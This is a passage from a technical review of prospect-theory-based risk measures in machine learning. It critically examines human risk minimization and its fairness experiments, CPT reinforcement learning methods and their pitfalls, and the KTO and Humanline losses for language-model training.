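The first experiment uses artificial data. Each example has five features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the target is their sum plus a little noise. In the 5% of examples where the first feature exceeds 1.645, the target includes that feature a second time. The right coefficient on the first feature is 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority, but a linear model must use the same coefficient for both. Minimizing the average squared error gives a coefficient of about 1.22, which is closer to the majority's.

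Leqi and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples and tested on 20,000. For every b below 1 that they tried, minimizing human risk gave a lower minority loss than minimizing the average loss, and the difference disappeared as b approached 1. Minimizing CVaR over a small fraction of the worst losses lowered the minority loss further but raised the majority loss more.

Leqi and colleagues plotted these results as curves. Wong, Huang and colleagues (2022) repeated the set-up in *RiskyZoo*, a software library that Leqi helped to write, and reported the numbers. They set b to 0, the most extreme weighting curve, which gives no weight to a loss in the middle of the ranking.

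| Measure minimized in training | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.04 | 2.81 | 0.17 |
| Human risk (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 0.11 | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| Average plus half the variance | 0.12 | 1.45 | 0.19 |
| Exponential utility | 0.13 | 1.42 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Minimizing human risk cut the minority's loss by almost half and barely changed the overall average. But two standard measures not based on human perception, one using variance and the other exponential utility, did about as well. Any measure that penalizes large losses more than the average does would help here, because almost all large losses come from the minority. The experiment confirms the mechanism under favourable conditions but gives no reason to prefer a weighting curve taken from psychology.

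Human risk did less well in another of Wong and colleagues' tests, where the class that made up 10% of the training data made up most of the test data. The model trained on average loss classified 20% of test cases correctly. Human risk raised this to 28%, exponential utility to 41%, the variance penalty to 43% and CVaR to 59%. Random guessing between the two classes would be correct about 50% of the time.

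### Reoffending and faces

In the second experiment, Leqi and colleagues used records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset to predict who would reoffend. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. Seven yes-or-no attributes were each common enough to split the defendants into two groups. For each attribute, the researchers recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates.

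The model trained on human risk made more errors than the one trained on average loss, but its worst-group error rates were more similar across attributes. Leqi and colleagues interpret this to mean that training on human risk avoids very bad performance for any group, though average performance is somewhat worse. Similar error rates don't establish this, because they can also result from a model getting worse for the groups on which it was most accurate.

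The third experiment used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether each person was male or female, and compared its performance on white people with its performance on everyone else. Besides minimizing average loss and human risk, they tested reweighing, an established method that adjusts the weights of the training examples so that the label no longer depends statistically on race. They trained the network from 10 random starting points with each method, and the table shows the averages and standard deviations over those runs.

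| | Human risk | Reweighing | Average loss | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8751 ± 0.0052 | 0.8767 ± 0.0067 | 0.8767 ± 0.0060 | 1 |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.0825 ± 0.0220 | −0.0875 ± 0.0212 | −0.0881 ± 0.0208 | 0 |
| Disparate impact | 0.8475 ± 0.0411 | 0.8396 ± 0.0390 | 0.8368 ± 0.0386 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.0440 ± 0.0261 | −0.0518 ± 0.0253 | −0.0502 ± 0.0263 | 0 |
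| Average odds difference | −0.0116 ± 0.0202 | −0.0165 ± 0.0177 | −0.0173 ± 0.0188 | 0 |
| Theil index | 0.0859 ± 0.0058 | 0.0824 ± 0.0038 | 0.0855 ± 0.0071 | 0 |

Statistical parity difference is the gap between the two groups in how often the model predicts "female", and disparate impact is the ratio of those rates. Equal opportunity difference is the gap in how often the model recognizes women correctly. Average odds difference averages that gap with the gap in how often the model mistakes men for women. The Theil index measures how unequally the model's errors fall on individuals.

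Minimizing human risk looks slightly better than minimizing average loss on four of the five fairness metrics and slightly worse on the Theil index, but the differences are too small to support a conclusion. On statistical parity, the two methods differ by 0.0056. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0096, so a difference this large would often arise by chance. No difference between the two methods in the table, including the small loss of accuracy, exceeds 0.7 standard errors. With this much variation, it would take roughly 230 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.0056.

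Several of the metrics are calculated from the same rates, so the four favourable results are not four separate pieces of evidence. The sixth metric that Liu and colleagues list, the difference in false negative rates, is the equal opportunity difference with its sign reversed.

Leqi and colleagues concluded that both reweighing and human risk do better on fairness than average loss. But for human risk, the data are compatible with a small improvement, no effect or a small deterioration. Human risk has one practical advantage over reweighing. It never uses the race labels, so a designer could apply it to data that doesn't record group membership.

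### The reviewers' objections

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The reviewers liked the idea of borrowing from behavioural economics but doubted much of the argument, and the meta-reviewer called the work "a borderline paper".

Two of the three reviewers asked why human risk should lead to fairness. One accepted that it avoids drastic losses but saw no reason why minority groups would be the ones suffering them. The final paper gives no theoretical argument for the link, but states it as a hypothesis and tests it. The link can fail. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the data and all its losses lie between the 60th and 80th percentiles, so the model serves this group worse than it serves most people. With the usual polynomial, the group's total weight is w(0.8) − w(0.6), or about 13%, down from 20% in ordinary training. So although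 human risk helps a minority whose losses are extreme, it can harm one whose losses are only moderately high.

The third reviewer suspected that a purely risk-averse measure such as CVaR could achieve many of the same goals as human risk, and worried that human risk's extra weight on very low losses might cause unfairness. The final paper includes CVaR in only the regression experiment, one of three, where CVaR protected the minority better but did worse for the majority.

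CVaR has a weakness that human risk may avoid. Wong and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the training data of a simple two-class problem and tested the models on clean data. The model trained on CVaR over the worst 30% of losses classified only 62% of test cases correctly. It gave both classes nearly equal probability everywhere, which prevents large losses but barely distinguishes the classes. The model trained on human risk classified 95% correctly because human risk still gives weight to examples the model fits well. However, the model trained on average loss did equally well for the same reason, and with b at 0.8 human risk was already close to average loss.

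The third reviewer was mainly concerned about the losses. CPT describes choices about money, but classifiers train on surrogate losses, which are smooth stand-ins for the error count. For example, the logistic loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gave it 49%, the loss is 0.71, and if it gave it 1%, the loss is 4.6, although each prediction counts as one error. People may not weight such quantities as they weight dollars.

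In the final paper, Leqi and colleagues argue that a surrogate loss is usually an upper bound on the original loss, so the aversion to large losses carries over to the original. This argument fails for classification, where the original loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A model that is wrong in a share e of cases then has a human risk of w(e). Because w is an increasing function, the model with the fewest errors has both the lowest human risk and the lowest average loss. Any difference that human risk makes to a classifier must therefore come from the surrogate, whose scale a programmer chose for mathematical convenience.

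A related objection was that the paper mixes two kinds of decision. A person who prefers a model that always loses 5.01 to one that occasionally loses 100 is choosing between models, while the fairness experiments are about a trained model's decisions on individual cases. Leqi and colleagues reply that the two are closely related, because ordinary training selects a model for being accurate on individual cases. This is true, but people's preferences between models may still not show what they want from a model's decisions on individual cases.

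The third reviewer also wrote that the paper was missing "the 'human' in human risk minimization". The experiments had no human participants. The only human element is the weighting curve, which is modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's. Leqi and colleagues say that in practice the curve's parameters, a and b, depend on the application and the user.

### Later work on general risk measures

The 2019 paper left open whether a low human risk on the training data implies a low human risk on new data. A program that searches through many models may pick one whose risk happens to be lower on the training data than on new data. Ruling this out requires the estimated risk to be close to the true risk for all the models at once, a property called uniform convergence. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) credits Khim and colleagues, a group that included Leqi and both coauthors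 from the 2019 paper, with working out conditions for this when the weights depend on rank.

That result applied to one risk measure at a time. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, extended it to a large family of measures at once. They first bounded the error in the estimated distribution of losses for every model in the class. That bound carries over to CVaR and to human risk with the polynomial curve because their weighting curves have finite slopes. When the class of models is simple enough, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it.

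To support their training rule, they also proved that the weighted total has a well-defined gradient almost everywhere. They add a little random noise to each step to avoid the exceptions. If the total is also smooth enough, the average size of the gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues. The program then approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though this may not be the best solution. The method has to sort all the losses at every step, and the researchers left a version for small batches of data to future work.

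As a demonstration, they scored five image classifiers with nearly the same accuracy, between 69.0% and 69.8%, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set. ResNet-18 had the lowest average loss. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the lowest human risk belonged to GoogLeNet instead, but with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 ResNet-18 was ahead again. The choice of "human" parameters therefore decided which model came first, and no data about people determined it. (The table is no use for comparing human risk with CVaR over the worst 5%. Its CVaR figures all equal the average loss divided by 0.95, which is what the worst 95% of cases would give if the best 5% had almost no loss.)

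Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization*, minimized human risk with a different method, which splits each round into two easier problems. One adjusts the model's scores while keeping them in order, and the other fits the parameters to the adjusted scores. They proved that the method reaches an approximate stationary point when the weights depend only on rank. If the weights also depend on a reference point, as in full CPT, the proof needs the extra assumption that solving the first problem never makes the total worse.

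Their experiment also measured fairness. The new method reached a human-risk objective of 0.496, compared with 0.609 for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and raised accuracy from 63% to 78%. The statistical parity difference fell from 0.046 to 0.030, but the gap in false negative rates between the groups grew from 0.016 to 0.052. Xiao and colleagues describe the results as better on almost all fairness metrics. The experiment compared optimization methods, not risk measures, so it can't show whether minimizing human risk is fairer than minimizing average loss. Still, of the four methods tested, the one with the lowest human risk had the largest gap in false negative rates, a common measure of fairness. This counts against the idea that lowering human risk automatically makes a model fairer.

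Later users also chose the weighting curve to suit the task. Wong and colleagues trained an image classifier after replacing 80% of the training labels at random. Human risk with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 gave a test accuracy of 51%, against 47% for average loss. These settings weight the lowest losses at about 3.3 times their probability and the highest at only 1.6 times. This helps with bad labels because examples the model fits well are more likely to be labelled correctly. Since the curve gives the best outcomes more weight than the worst, the improvement does not come from the aversion to drastic losses that motivated the 2019 paper.

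In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the user explicitly chooses the weights, and people rate how bad a language model's responses to a sample of prompts are. The method then picks a system setting that keeps the reweighted risk below a target α with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user also chooses α and δ. The ratings provide the human data on outcomes that the 2019 experiments lacked, but the weights don't have to match how anyone perceives probability.

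## What changes when an agent optimizes perceived risk over many steps?

A reinforcement-learning agent makes a series of choices, and chance can affect what happens after each one. Its designer therefore has to decide whether to apply the weighting curve once, to the return of the whole run, or separately at every step. The two methods can favour different policies under perception-based measures, although they give the same answer for the plain average.

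### Estimating the score of a whole run

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) applied CPT to the whole return in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, which they describe as the first work to combine CPT with reinforcement learning. The agent searches for the policy whose return distribution has the highest CPT value.

The agent doesn't know the return distribution, so it has to estimate the score from sample runs. It runs the policy n times, sorts the returns and treats each one as an outcome with probability 1/n. The decision weights are then differences between neighbouring values of w, as in the lateness table. (The formula printed in the 2015 paper leaves out the highest gain and gives each lower gain the weight of the one above it. The error disappears as n grows. But if one run in ten returns 10 and the others return 0, the printed formula gives a score of 0, while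 the polynomial curve should give 2.01.)

Small samples also bias the estimate. With the polynomial curve (a = 0.5, b = 0.3), the delivery robot's fast route has a true score of about 5.3. If the robot bases each estimate on a single trip, the estimate equals that trip's return, and the average of many estimates is 8, the plain expectation. With 10 trips per estimate the average is about 6.0, and with 100 trips it is about 5.4. Training on small batches therefore makes the agent behave more like an ordinary one than it would if it optimized the true score.

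Prashanth and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true score and worked out how many runs it needs. If the weighting curve has a finite slope everywhere, four times as many runs halve the error, as with an ordinary average. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains behaves like a power of 0.61 near its steep ends, so the guarantee requires almost ten times as many runs to halve the error.

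The same researchers suggest that CPT also makes an agent's choices less sensitive to errors in its model. In their example, one stock gains $10,000 with a probability of 0.1% and another always gains $11. An agent that maximizes expectation picks the second stock, but it would pick the first if the probability were 0.2%. A CPT agent using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates picks the first stock in both cases. However, the same error would change this agent's choice if the second stock paid $100, because it values the 0.1% chance as much as a sure gain of about $81 and the 0.2% chance as much as one of about $129.

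### Why the Bellman equation fails

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation, or state, is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. An agent can therefore settle its last choice first and work backwards, without reconsidering later choices. This works because an average of averages, weighted by their probabilities, is the overall average.

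Suppose the robot has a 25% chance of receiving an extra parcel. If it gets one, it can leave the parcel at a reception desk for a sure reward of 4, or take it to the customer's door for an 80% chance that the customer is in and the reward is 5. If the customer is out, the reward is 0. Without a parcel, the return is 0. The desk and the door have the same average reward, so any preference between them comes from the weighting curve.

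Once the robot has the parcel, the desk scores 4 and the door scores 5 × w(0.8) = 3.33, so the backward method chooses the desk. Scoring the whole run from the start favors the door instead. The desk plan has a 25% chance of 4, which scores 4 × w(0.25) = 1.53, and the door plan has a 20% chance of 5, which scores 5 × w(0.2) = 1.67. The best plan for the whole run therefore includes a choice that scores worse on its own.

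The reason is the same as in the Allais choices. Going from certainty to 80% reduces the decision weight by a third, while going from 25% to 20% reduces it by only an eighth. The score of the later choice is not enough to calculate the score of the whole run.

### Searching by random perturbation

Prashanth and colleagues had no Bellman equation, so they searched directly among policies with adjustable parameters. Each round of the search has four steps.

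1. The program tosses a coin for each parameter and moves it up or down by a small amount δ.
2. It runs the changed policy many times and estimates the CPT value.
3. It makes the opposite changes to the original parameters and estimates the CPT value again.
4. For each parameter, it divides the difference between the two estimates by twice that parameter's shift, and takes a small step in the direction that this suggests.

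Each round needs only two batches of runs, however many parameters there are. But all the parameters move at once, so the estimate for one of them includes noise from the others. The search also has to shrink δ over time to become accurate, and dividing by a smaller δ magnifies the bias in the estimated scores, so the batches have to grow as the search goes on. If the batches are large enough and the score changes smoothly with the parameters, the search converges to points where small changes no longer help.

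The researchers tested the method on traffic lights in a simulated road network. They compared each road user's delay with the delay under lights on a fixed timetable, so a shorter delay counted as a gain. One policy minimized the average delay, a second used CPT's outcome-value function with undistorted probabilities, and a third used full CPT. In 100 test runs, the full-CPT policy had the highest CPT values and the average-delay policy had the lowest. We'd expect this ranking, because only the full-CPT policy was trained to maximize CPT value.

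The fixed timetable had a CPT value of −46.14, even though the reference point came from its own delays. Loss aversion probably explains the negative value. Delays vary around the reference point, and those above it count 2.25 times as much as those below.

Each estimate in this experiment combined the delays of different road users on the same route. The weighting curve therefore gave extra weight to the road users with the shortest and longest delays. As with human risk and fairness, applying a model of one person's gambles to outcomes spread across many people needs a separate justification.

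### Why the best policy may be random

Under expected utility, the score of a random choice between two options always lies between their separate scores, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. With a weighting curve, the random choice can score higher than the better option.

Suppose an agent can take a sure 2 or a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. The polynomial curve, applied to the chance of gaining at least each amount, gives the sure option a score of 2.00 and the gamble a score of 10 × w(0.1), or about 2.01. If the agent gambles with a probability of 0.8 and takes the sure 2 otherwise, it has an 8% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of 2. The chance of getting at least 2 is then 28%, so the score is

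2 × w(0.28) + 8 × w(0.08) = 0.81 + 1.33 = 2.14.

| Probability of gambling | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.24 | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.01 |

Mixing helps because it changes the rank of the outcome 2. For an agent that always takes the sure option, 2 is the only outcome and gets a weight of 1. For an agent that usually gambles and usually gets nothing, 2 is one of the better results, and its weight is about 1.2 times its probability. In the best mixture, the agent gambles with probability of about 0.82. This mixture has a high score, but its average return is only about 1.2.

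The delivery robot has a similar incentive to mix routes. Under the polynomial curve, always taking the slow route scores 7 and always taking the fast one through the crowded square scores 5.3, but taking the fast route on 11% of trips scores about 7.13. The mixture scores higher because quick trips become a fairly rare good outcome, and their weight is twice their probability. If the designer adopted human risk to keep the robot away from pedestrians, she would have to forbid the mixture separately.

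*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) also proves that the best policy may need to be random. Its example uses a probability-weighting curve that gives the best 10% of outcomes five times their actual weight. A sure reward of 1 then scores 1, and an even chance of 1.5 or nothing scores 1.08, but randomly taking the gamble one time in five and the sure reward otherwise scores 1.19. The paper leaves open whether any curve other than the diagonal, which does not distort probabilities, always allows a best policy without randomness.

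### Why the agent may need a record of its reward so far

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can ignore how it reached its current state if the state contains everything relevant to the future. An agent that optimizes a CPT value may also need to track the reward it has already collected.

In a simple example, a run has two rewards. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent can take a sure 1 or an even chance of 0 or 2. Lepel and Barakat use this set-up with different curves. Every policy has an average return of 1.5. With the polynomial curve, a policy whose choice doesn't depend on the first reward also scores exactly 1.5, no matter how often it gambles.

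A policy that gambles only after a first reward of 1 scores 1.76. Its return is 3 in a quarter of runs and 1 in the rest, so its rare outcome is a good one. Gambling only after a first reward of 0 would make the rare outcome a return of 0 and lower the score to 1.24. The agent needs a record of the first reward to tell these two cases apart.

Lepel and Barakat prove that, for any measure that depends only on the distribution of returns, the agent needs to know only the current state, the time and the accumulated reward. If two histories lead to the same state at the same time with the same reward so far, they have the same possible futures and totals. A policy that treats them differently can therefore be replaced by one that treats them alike and chooses actions in the same overall proportions. The proof covers runs with a fixed number of steps, where the state and the action determine the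 reward.

Maximizing expected utility usually requires the record too. Lepel and Barakat cite a result by Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder that the record is unnecessary only when the utility curve is linear or exponential. Probability weighting can make it necessary again even with an exponential curve, and only the weighting creates a need for randomness.

### A gradient for the CPT value

The perturbation method learns only whether a change in the parameters raised the score. Lepel and Barakat derived a formula that also uses the actions within each run. In the simplest form of ordinary policy-gradient training, the program makes the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the run's return R. Their theorem replaces R with a different number, φ(R):

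gradient of the score = E[φ(R) × Σ ∇ log π(action | history)].

Here π(action | history) is the probability the policy gives to the chosen action, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The sum covers all actions in the run.

The factor φ(R) is the run's contribution to the CPT value. For a gain,

φ(R) = ∫₀^{v(R)} w⁺′(P(v(R′) > z)) dz,

where v is the outcome-value function, w⁺′ is the slope of the weighting function for gains and R′ is the return of another run under the same policy. The formula divides the subjective value of the gain into thin layers. Each layer counts in proportion to the slope of the weighting function at the chance of exceeding it, so layers that few runs reach count for more. For a loss, φ is minus the corresponding integral with w⁻′. If the weighting functions are diagonal and outcomes keep their face value, φ(R) is simply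 R and the formula becomes the ordinary one.

In the gamble from the table, when the agent gambles with a probability of 0.8, a return of 2 counts as 2 × w′(0.28) = 1.41, a return of 10 counts as 1.41 + 8 × w′(0.08) = 15.67, and a return of 0 counts as 0. The gamble returns 10 one time in ten, so on average it counts as 1.57. This is more than the sure option's 1.41, so the training step makes gambling more likely. At a gambling probability of 0.9, the sure return of 2 is rarer and counts as 2.21, while the gamble counts as 1.59 on average, so the step makes gambling less likely. Training settles at a gambling probability of about 0.82.

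However, the result depends on where training starts. At a starting gambling probability of 0.1, the sure 2 counts as 3.42 and the gamble as 2.20. Training therefore reduces the probability to almost zero, and the score ends near 2.00 instead of 2.14. The same happens from any starting probability below about 0.24.

The algorithm sorts one set of runs by return to estimate φ, then applies the estimate to the actions in a second set. Lepel and Barakat prove that the number of runs needed for an accurate gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If the batches keep growing, training converges to stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Bringing the gradient below a small size ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs in total. But the sure 2 in the table is also a stationary point, so these results don't guarantee that training finds the best policy.

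The proofs require a curve whose slope changes gradually. The polynomial meets this condition, but the Tversky–Kahneman and Prelec curves are too steep at their ends. Lepel and Barakat suggest cutting off a small piece at each end of these curves and stretching the middle to fill the range from 0 to 1. This limits the extra weight given to very rare events, where these curves differ most from the polynomial.

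A designer who wants only probability weighting can use more specialized methods. Lepel and Barakat describe a policy-gradient algorithm by Nithia Vijayan and Prashanth for measures, such as human risk, that have no reference point or outcome-value function. They also describe a 2025 method by Soumen Pachal and colleagues that uses the curvature of the score as well as its slope. This method needs on the order of 1/ε³ runs and gives a stronger guarantee, because it can avoid some points where the slope is zero but the score could still rise.

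All this assumes that the designer already knows the weighting and outcome-value functions. Lepel and Barakat suggest taking them from experts, surveys or earlier behavioural studies, and leave learning them from data to future work. The agent can learn about its environment by trial and error, but it would not learn from training that the designer had chosen the wrong functions for the user. Lepel and Barakat list such errors among the risks of the approach, along with the use of behavioural models to manipulate people.

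### What the simulations show

Lepel and Barakat first tested their algorithm on a choice between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing, and on the same choice with losses. The CPT agent took the sure gain but gambled on the losses. An ordinary agent gambled on the gains and took the sure loss. An agent with a concave exponential utility took the sure option both times.

An expected-utility agent can make both of the CPT agent's choices if its utility curve has the same S-shape, although Lepel and Barakat conclude that it cannot. With their exponent of 0.6, the sure gain of 2 is worth 1.52 and the even chance of gaining 5 is worth half of 2.63, or 1.31, so the agent takes the sure gain. For losses, both values are multiplied by −2.5, so the agent prefers the gamble. Because this calculation reproduces both choices with undistorted probabilities, the experiment does not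 show any effect of probability weighting.

Another simulation was meant to show such an effect. The agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to reach a goal worth 50,000. One square gives a reward of 1,000,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise a penalty of 1,000. The CPT agent was more likely to step onto that square than an agent trained with an exponential utility, and Lepel and Barakat attribute this partly to the CPT agent overweighting the 1% probability. But the square is worth 9,010 on average, so an agent with no distortion would also have a reason to visit it. A square with a negative average reward would have been a better test.

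In a simulation of Bitcoin trading, agents with lower reference points achieved higher CPT values because more results count as gains when the reference point is lower. The higher values don't mean that the agents made more money.

The comparison with the perturbation method is more informative. On grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 squares, the gradient method scaled better as the grid grew, as the theory predicts. However, the simulations departed from the theory by giving the networks the current state and at most one earlier state instead of the accumulated reward. Lepel and Barakat found this sufficient for their simple tasks, but it leaves the use of accumulated reward largely untested.

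### Distorting each step instead

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* takes the other approach and applies CPT at every step. The researchers define the value of a state by an equation like Bellman's:

V(state) = CPT[cost now + γ × average V(next state)],

where γ is the discount factor. Algorithms that work backwards or update a table of estimates can then be used again. Lepel and Barakat also credit Vivek Borkar and Siddharth Chandak with a CPT version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate for every action in every state.

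The equation in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* uses CPT to distort only the probabilities of the immediate cost, and averages over the next states with their true probabilities. A 1% chance of collision therefore gets no extra weight if the designer models the collision as a move to a "crashed" state with a known cost, but the weighting applies if it is modeled as a random cost of crossing the square. Other researchers apply CPT to every transition, which avoids this difference.

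Even then, the result depends on how the designer divides a run into steps. Suppose a collision occurs only if a pedestrian steps out (a 10% chance) and the brakes then fail (another 10% chance). The 1% chance of a collision gets a weight of 2.4% when scored as a single event, but w(0.1) × w(0.1), or about 4.0%, when scored in two steps. This lowers the fast route's score from 5.3 to 1.9, although the route itself is unchanged. Step-by-step measures are therefore not law-invariant.

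The outcome-value function has a similar problem. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a sure loss of 10 has a subjective value of −17. If the agent has to wait a step before the loss and applies the function again, the value becomes −27, and after another step it is −41. Nothing happens in those steps, so the value changes only because the agent applies loss aversion again.

This also affects the proof that the method works. The researchers state that their update is a contraction, meaning it always brings two different sets of estimates closer together, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. But with Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate cost, one update turns estimates of −10 and −5 into −15.6 and −8.5, which widens the gap from 5 to 7.1. If outcomes keep their face value and only the probabilities are distorted, the score is translation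 invariant and the problem does not arise. Human risk is therefore safer to apply step by step than full CPT.

### Plans that change midway

The two approaches lead to different plans for the robot's extra parcel. When w is applied to the whole run, using the door scores 1.67 and using the desk scores 1.53, so the robot uses the door. When w is applied at each step, the desk still scores 1.53, but the door scores only w(0.25) × 3.33, or 1.27, so the robot uses the desk.

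A robot that scores whole runs may also abandon its original plan when nothing unexpected has happened, which economists call time inconsistency. At the start, it plans to go to the door because that plan scores 1.67, while going to the desk scores 1.53. If it receives the parcel and then replans the rest of the run, the desk scores 4 and the door 3.33, so it goes to the desk. It ends up following the plan that it initially scored lower.

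The designer can avoid this in two simple ways. One is to train a policy for the whole run and not let the robot replan. Lepel and Barakat's method works this way, and the robot would go to the door as planned. The other is to score each step separately. The robot then never has a reason to change its plan, because its first plan already uses the scores that its later choices will have.

Neither solution is clearly right. The door looked better at the start because the 75% chance of no parcel made the further risk of an absent customer seem small. A robot that still goes to the door once it has the parcel is acting on a possibility that no longer exists. Step-by-step scoring avoids this, but it makes the score depend on when chance events happen and on how the designer divides the run into steps. A ban on replanning would also stop a robot that constantly updates its route from responding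 properly to new information.

### Exact calculation when the probabilities are known

A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can calculate the best policy without trial and error. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* presents a method for problems in which the whole reward comes from the first target state the agent reaches. The method represents each policy by its probabilities of reaching the different outcomes, then searches the possible combinations for the one with the highest CPT value. It can get as close to the best value as the designer wants, but an exact answer is impractical because the usual curves involve roots, which produce irrational numbers.

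In these problems, the best policy may have to be random, but it needs no memory. This is compatible with Lepel and Barakat's result because the agent collects no reward before the end, so it has no earlier reward to record.

The paper's example is a choice between two bets. The safe one has a 95% chance of winning €20. The risky one has a 51% chance of winning €50, a 44% chance of losing €5 and a 5% chance of no change. The safe bet has the higher CPT value, although its average payoff is €19 against €23.30 for the risky one. But with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, choosing the risky bet 5% of the time and the safe bet otherwise raises the CPT value from 11.1 to about 11.5.

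Calculating the score of a fixed policy is fast, taking time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding the best policy is much harder and can take exponential time in the worst case. The search must handle several separate peaks, like the two in the table of gambles, but it stops after a finite number of steps with a known precision. The learning algorithms need no model of the environment, but they don't indicate how far their current policy is from the best one.

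## Does language-model training already reflect how people perceive probability?

Reinforcement learning is also a common way to train language models. The model is the policy, its actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) that it writes one after another, and the reward depends on how good the finished answer is. Two papers interpret the standard training methods through prospect theory. In 2024, *KTO* argued that these methods already contain something like an outcome-value function. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, added that some of them also contain something like probability weighting. (This is Sijia Liu, not the Liu Leqi who proposed human risk.)

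### An outcome-value function for answers

Prospect theory needs an outcome, and KTO (short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses a comparison between two models. Training starts from a copy of the model that stays frozen, called the reference model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the outcome is

z = log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_θ is the probability of the answer under the model in training and π_ref its probability under the reference model. If training has made an answer three times as likely, z is log 3, or about 1.1. The reference point z₀ is the average of z over the trained model's own answers, so it measures how far the model has moved overall.

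Each answer in the training data is labeled desirable or undesirable. Its subjective value is λ_D σ(β(z − z₀)) if it is desirable and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − z)) if it is not. Training raises the total of these values. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. The KTO researchers chose it because Tversky and Kahneman's power curve made the optimization numerically unstable. Both curves flatten with distance from the reference point.

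Calling z an outcome is odd, because Tversky and Kahneman's subjects judged sums of money, while someone reading an answer doesn't know how much more likely training has made it. *KTO* gives a partial justification. The usual training objective is the reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model. Once a model is optimal for that objective, β times z equals the answer's reward minus a number that depends only on the prompt. So z can stand in for quality at the end of training, but it may not before then.

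The same paper defines a wider class of "human-aware losses". A training loss belongs to this class if it averages a(y) × v(z − reference point), plus a constant, where a(y) is a coefficient for each answer and v is a curve that never decreases. The researchers prove that the class includes the standard methods DPO, which trains on pairs of answers where one is preferred, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. But the definition requires neither loss aversion nor curvature, so v can even be a straight line, which describes someone with no distortion.

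The researchers' tests of different curves are more informative. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with each curve and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mix of reasoning tasks.

| Version of the KTO loss | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (λ_D = λ_U = 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
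| Concave for losses as well as gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The S-shape clearly helped, but loss aversion did not. The standard version has no loss aversion, and weighting losses twice as heavily as gains, close to Tversky and Kahneman's ratio of 2.25, made both scores worse. The researchers recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, but giving undesirable answers more weight for tasks such as avoiding toxic text.

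The S-shape can also help for a statistical reason. An answer's influence on the model's parameters is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest at the reference point and fades in both directions. If the model assigns a very low probability to an answer labeled desirable, the label may be wrong, and the KTO loss gives that answer little influence. The researchers offer this explanation, which would hold even if people valued gains and losses linearly.

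Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, extend the approach to agents that control simulated machines. They add up the log-ratios of the actions in a stretch of behaviour, compare the total with a reference point and apply the logistic curve. They intend the weights on safe and unsafe behaviour to reflect loss aversion, but set them using the numbers of safe and unsafe examples and a tuning parameter, not how people perceive danger.

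KTO leaves out probability weighting because people do not see a language model's full distribution of answers. It keeps a value function, but the researchers wrote that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text.

### The case for adding probability weighting

In offline training, the model learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models. In online training, it writes new answers as it goes, a program or a person scores them, and the model learns from the scored answers. Online training usually gives better models but takes much longer. In Humanline, Liu and colleagues propose that online training works better because its data is closer to what people perceive the model to be capable of.

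They again treat z as the outcome. Applying Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve to the distribution of z gives a perceived distribution, ω, in which unusually good and bad answers count for more than their probability. If the training data comes from some other distribution Q, the error in the model's subjective value is at most

(largest size of v) × √(2 × KL(ω‖Q)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The error is zero if Q matches ω. Liu and colleagues then argue that online data comes closer to ω than offline data does.

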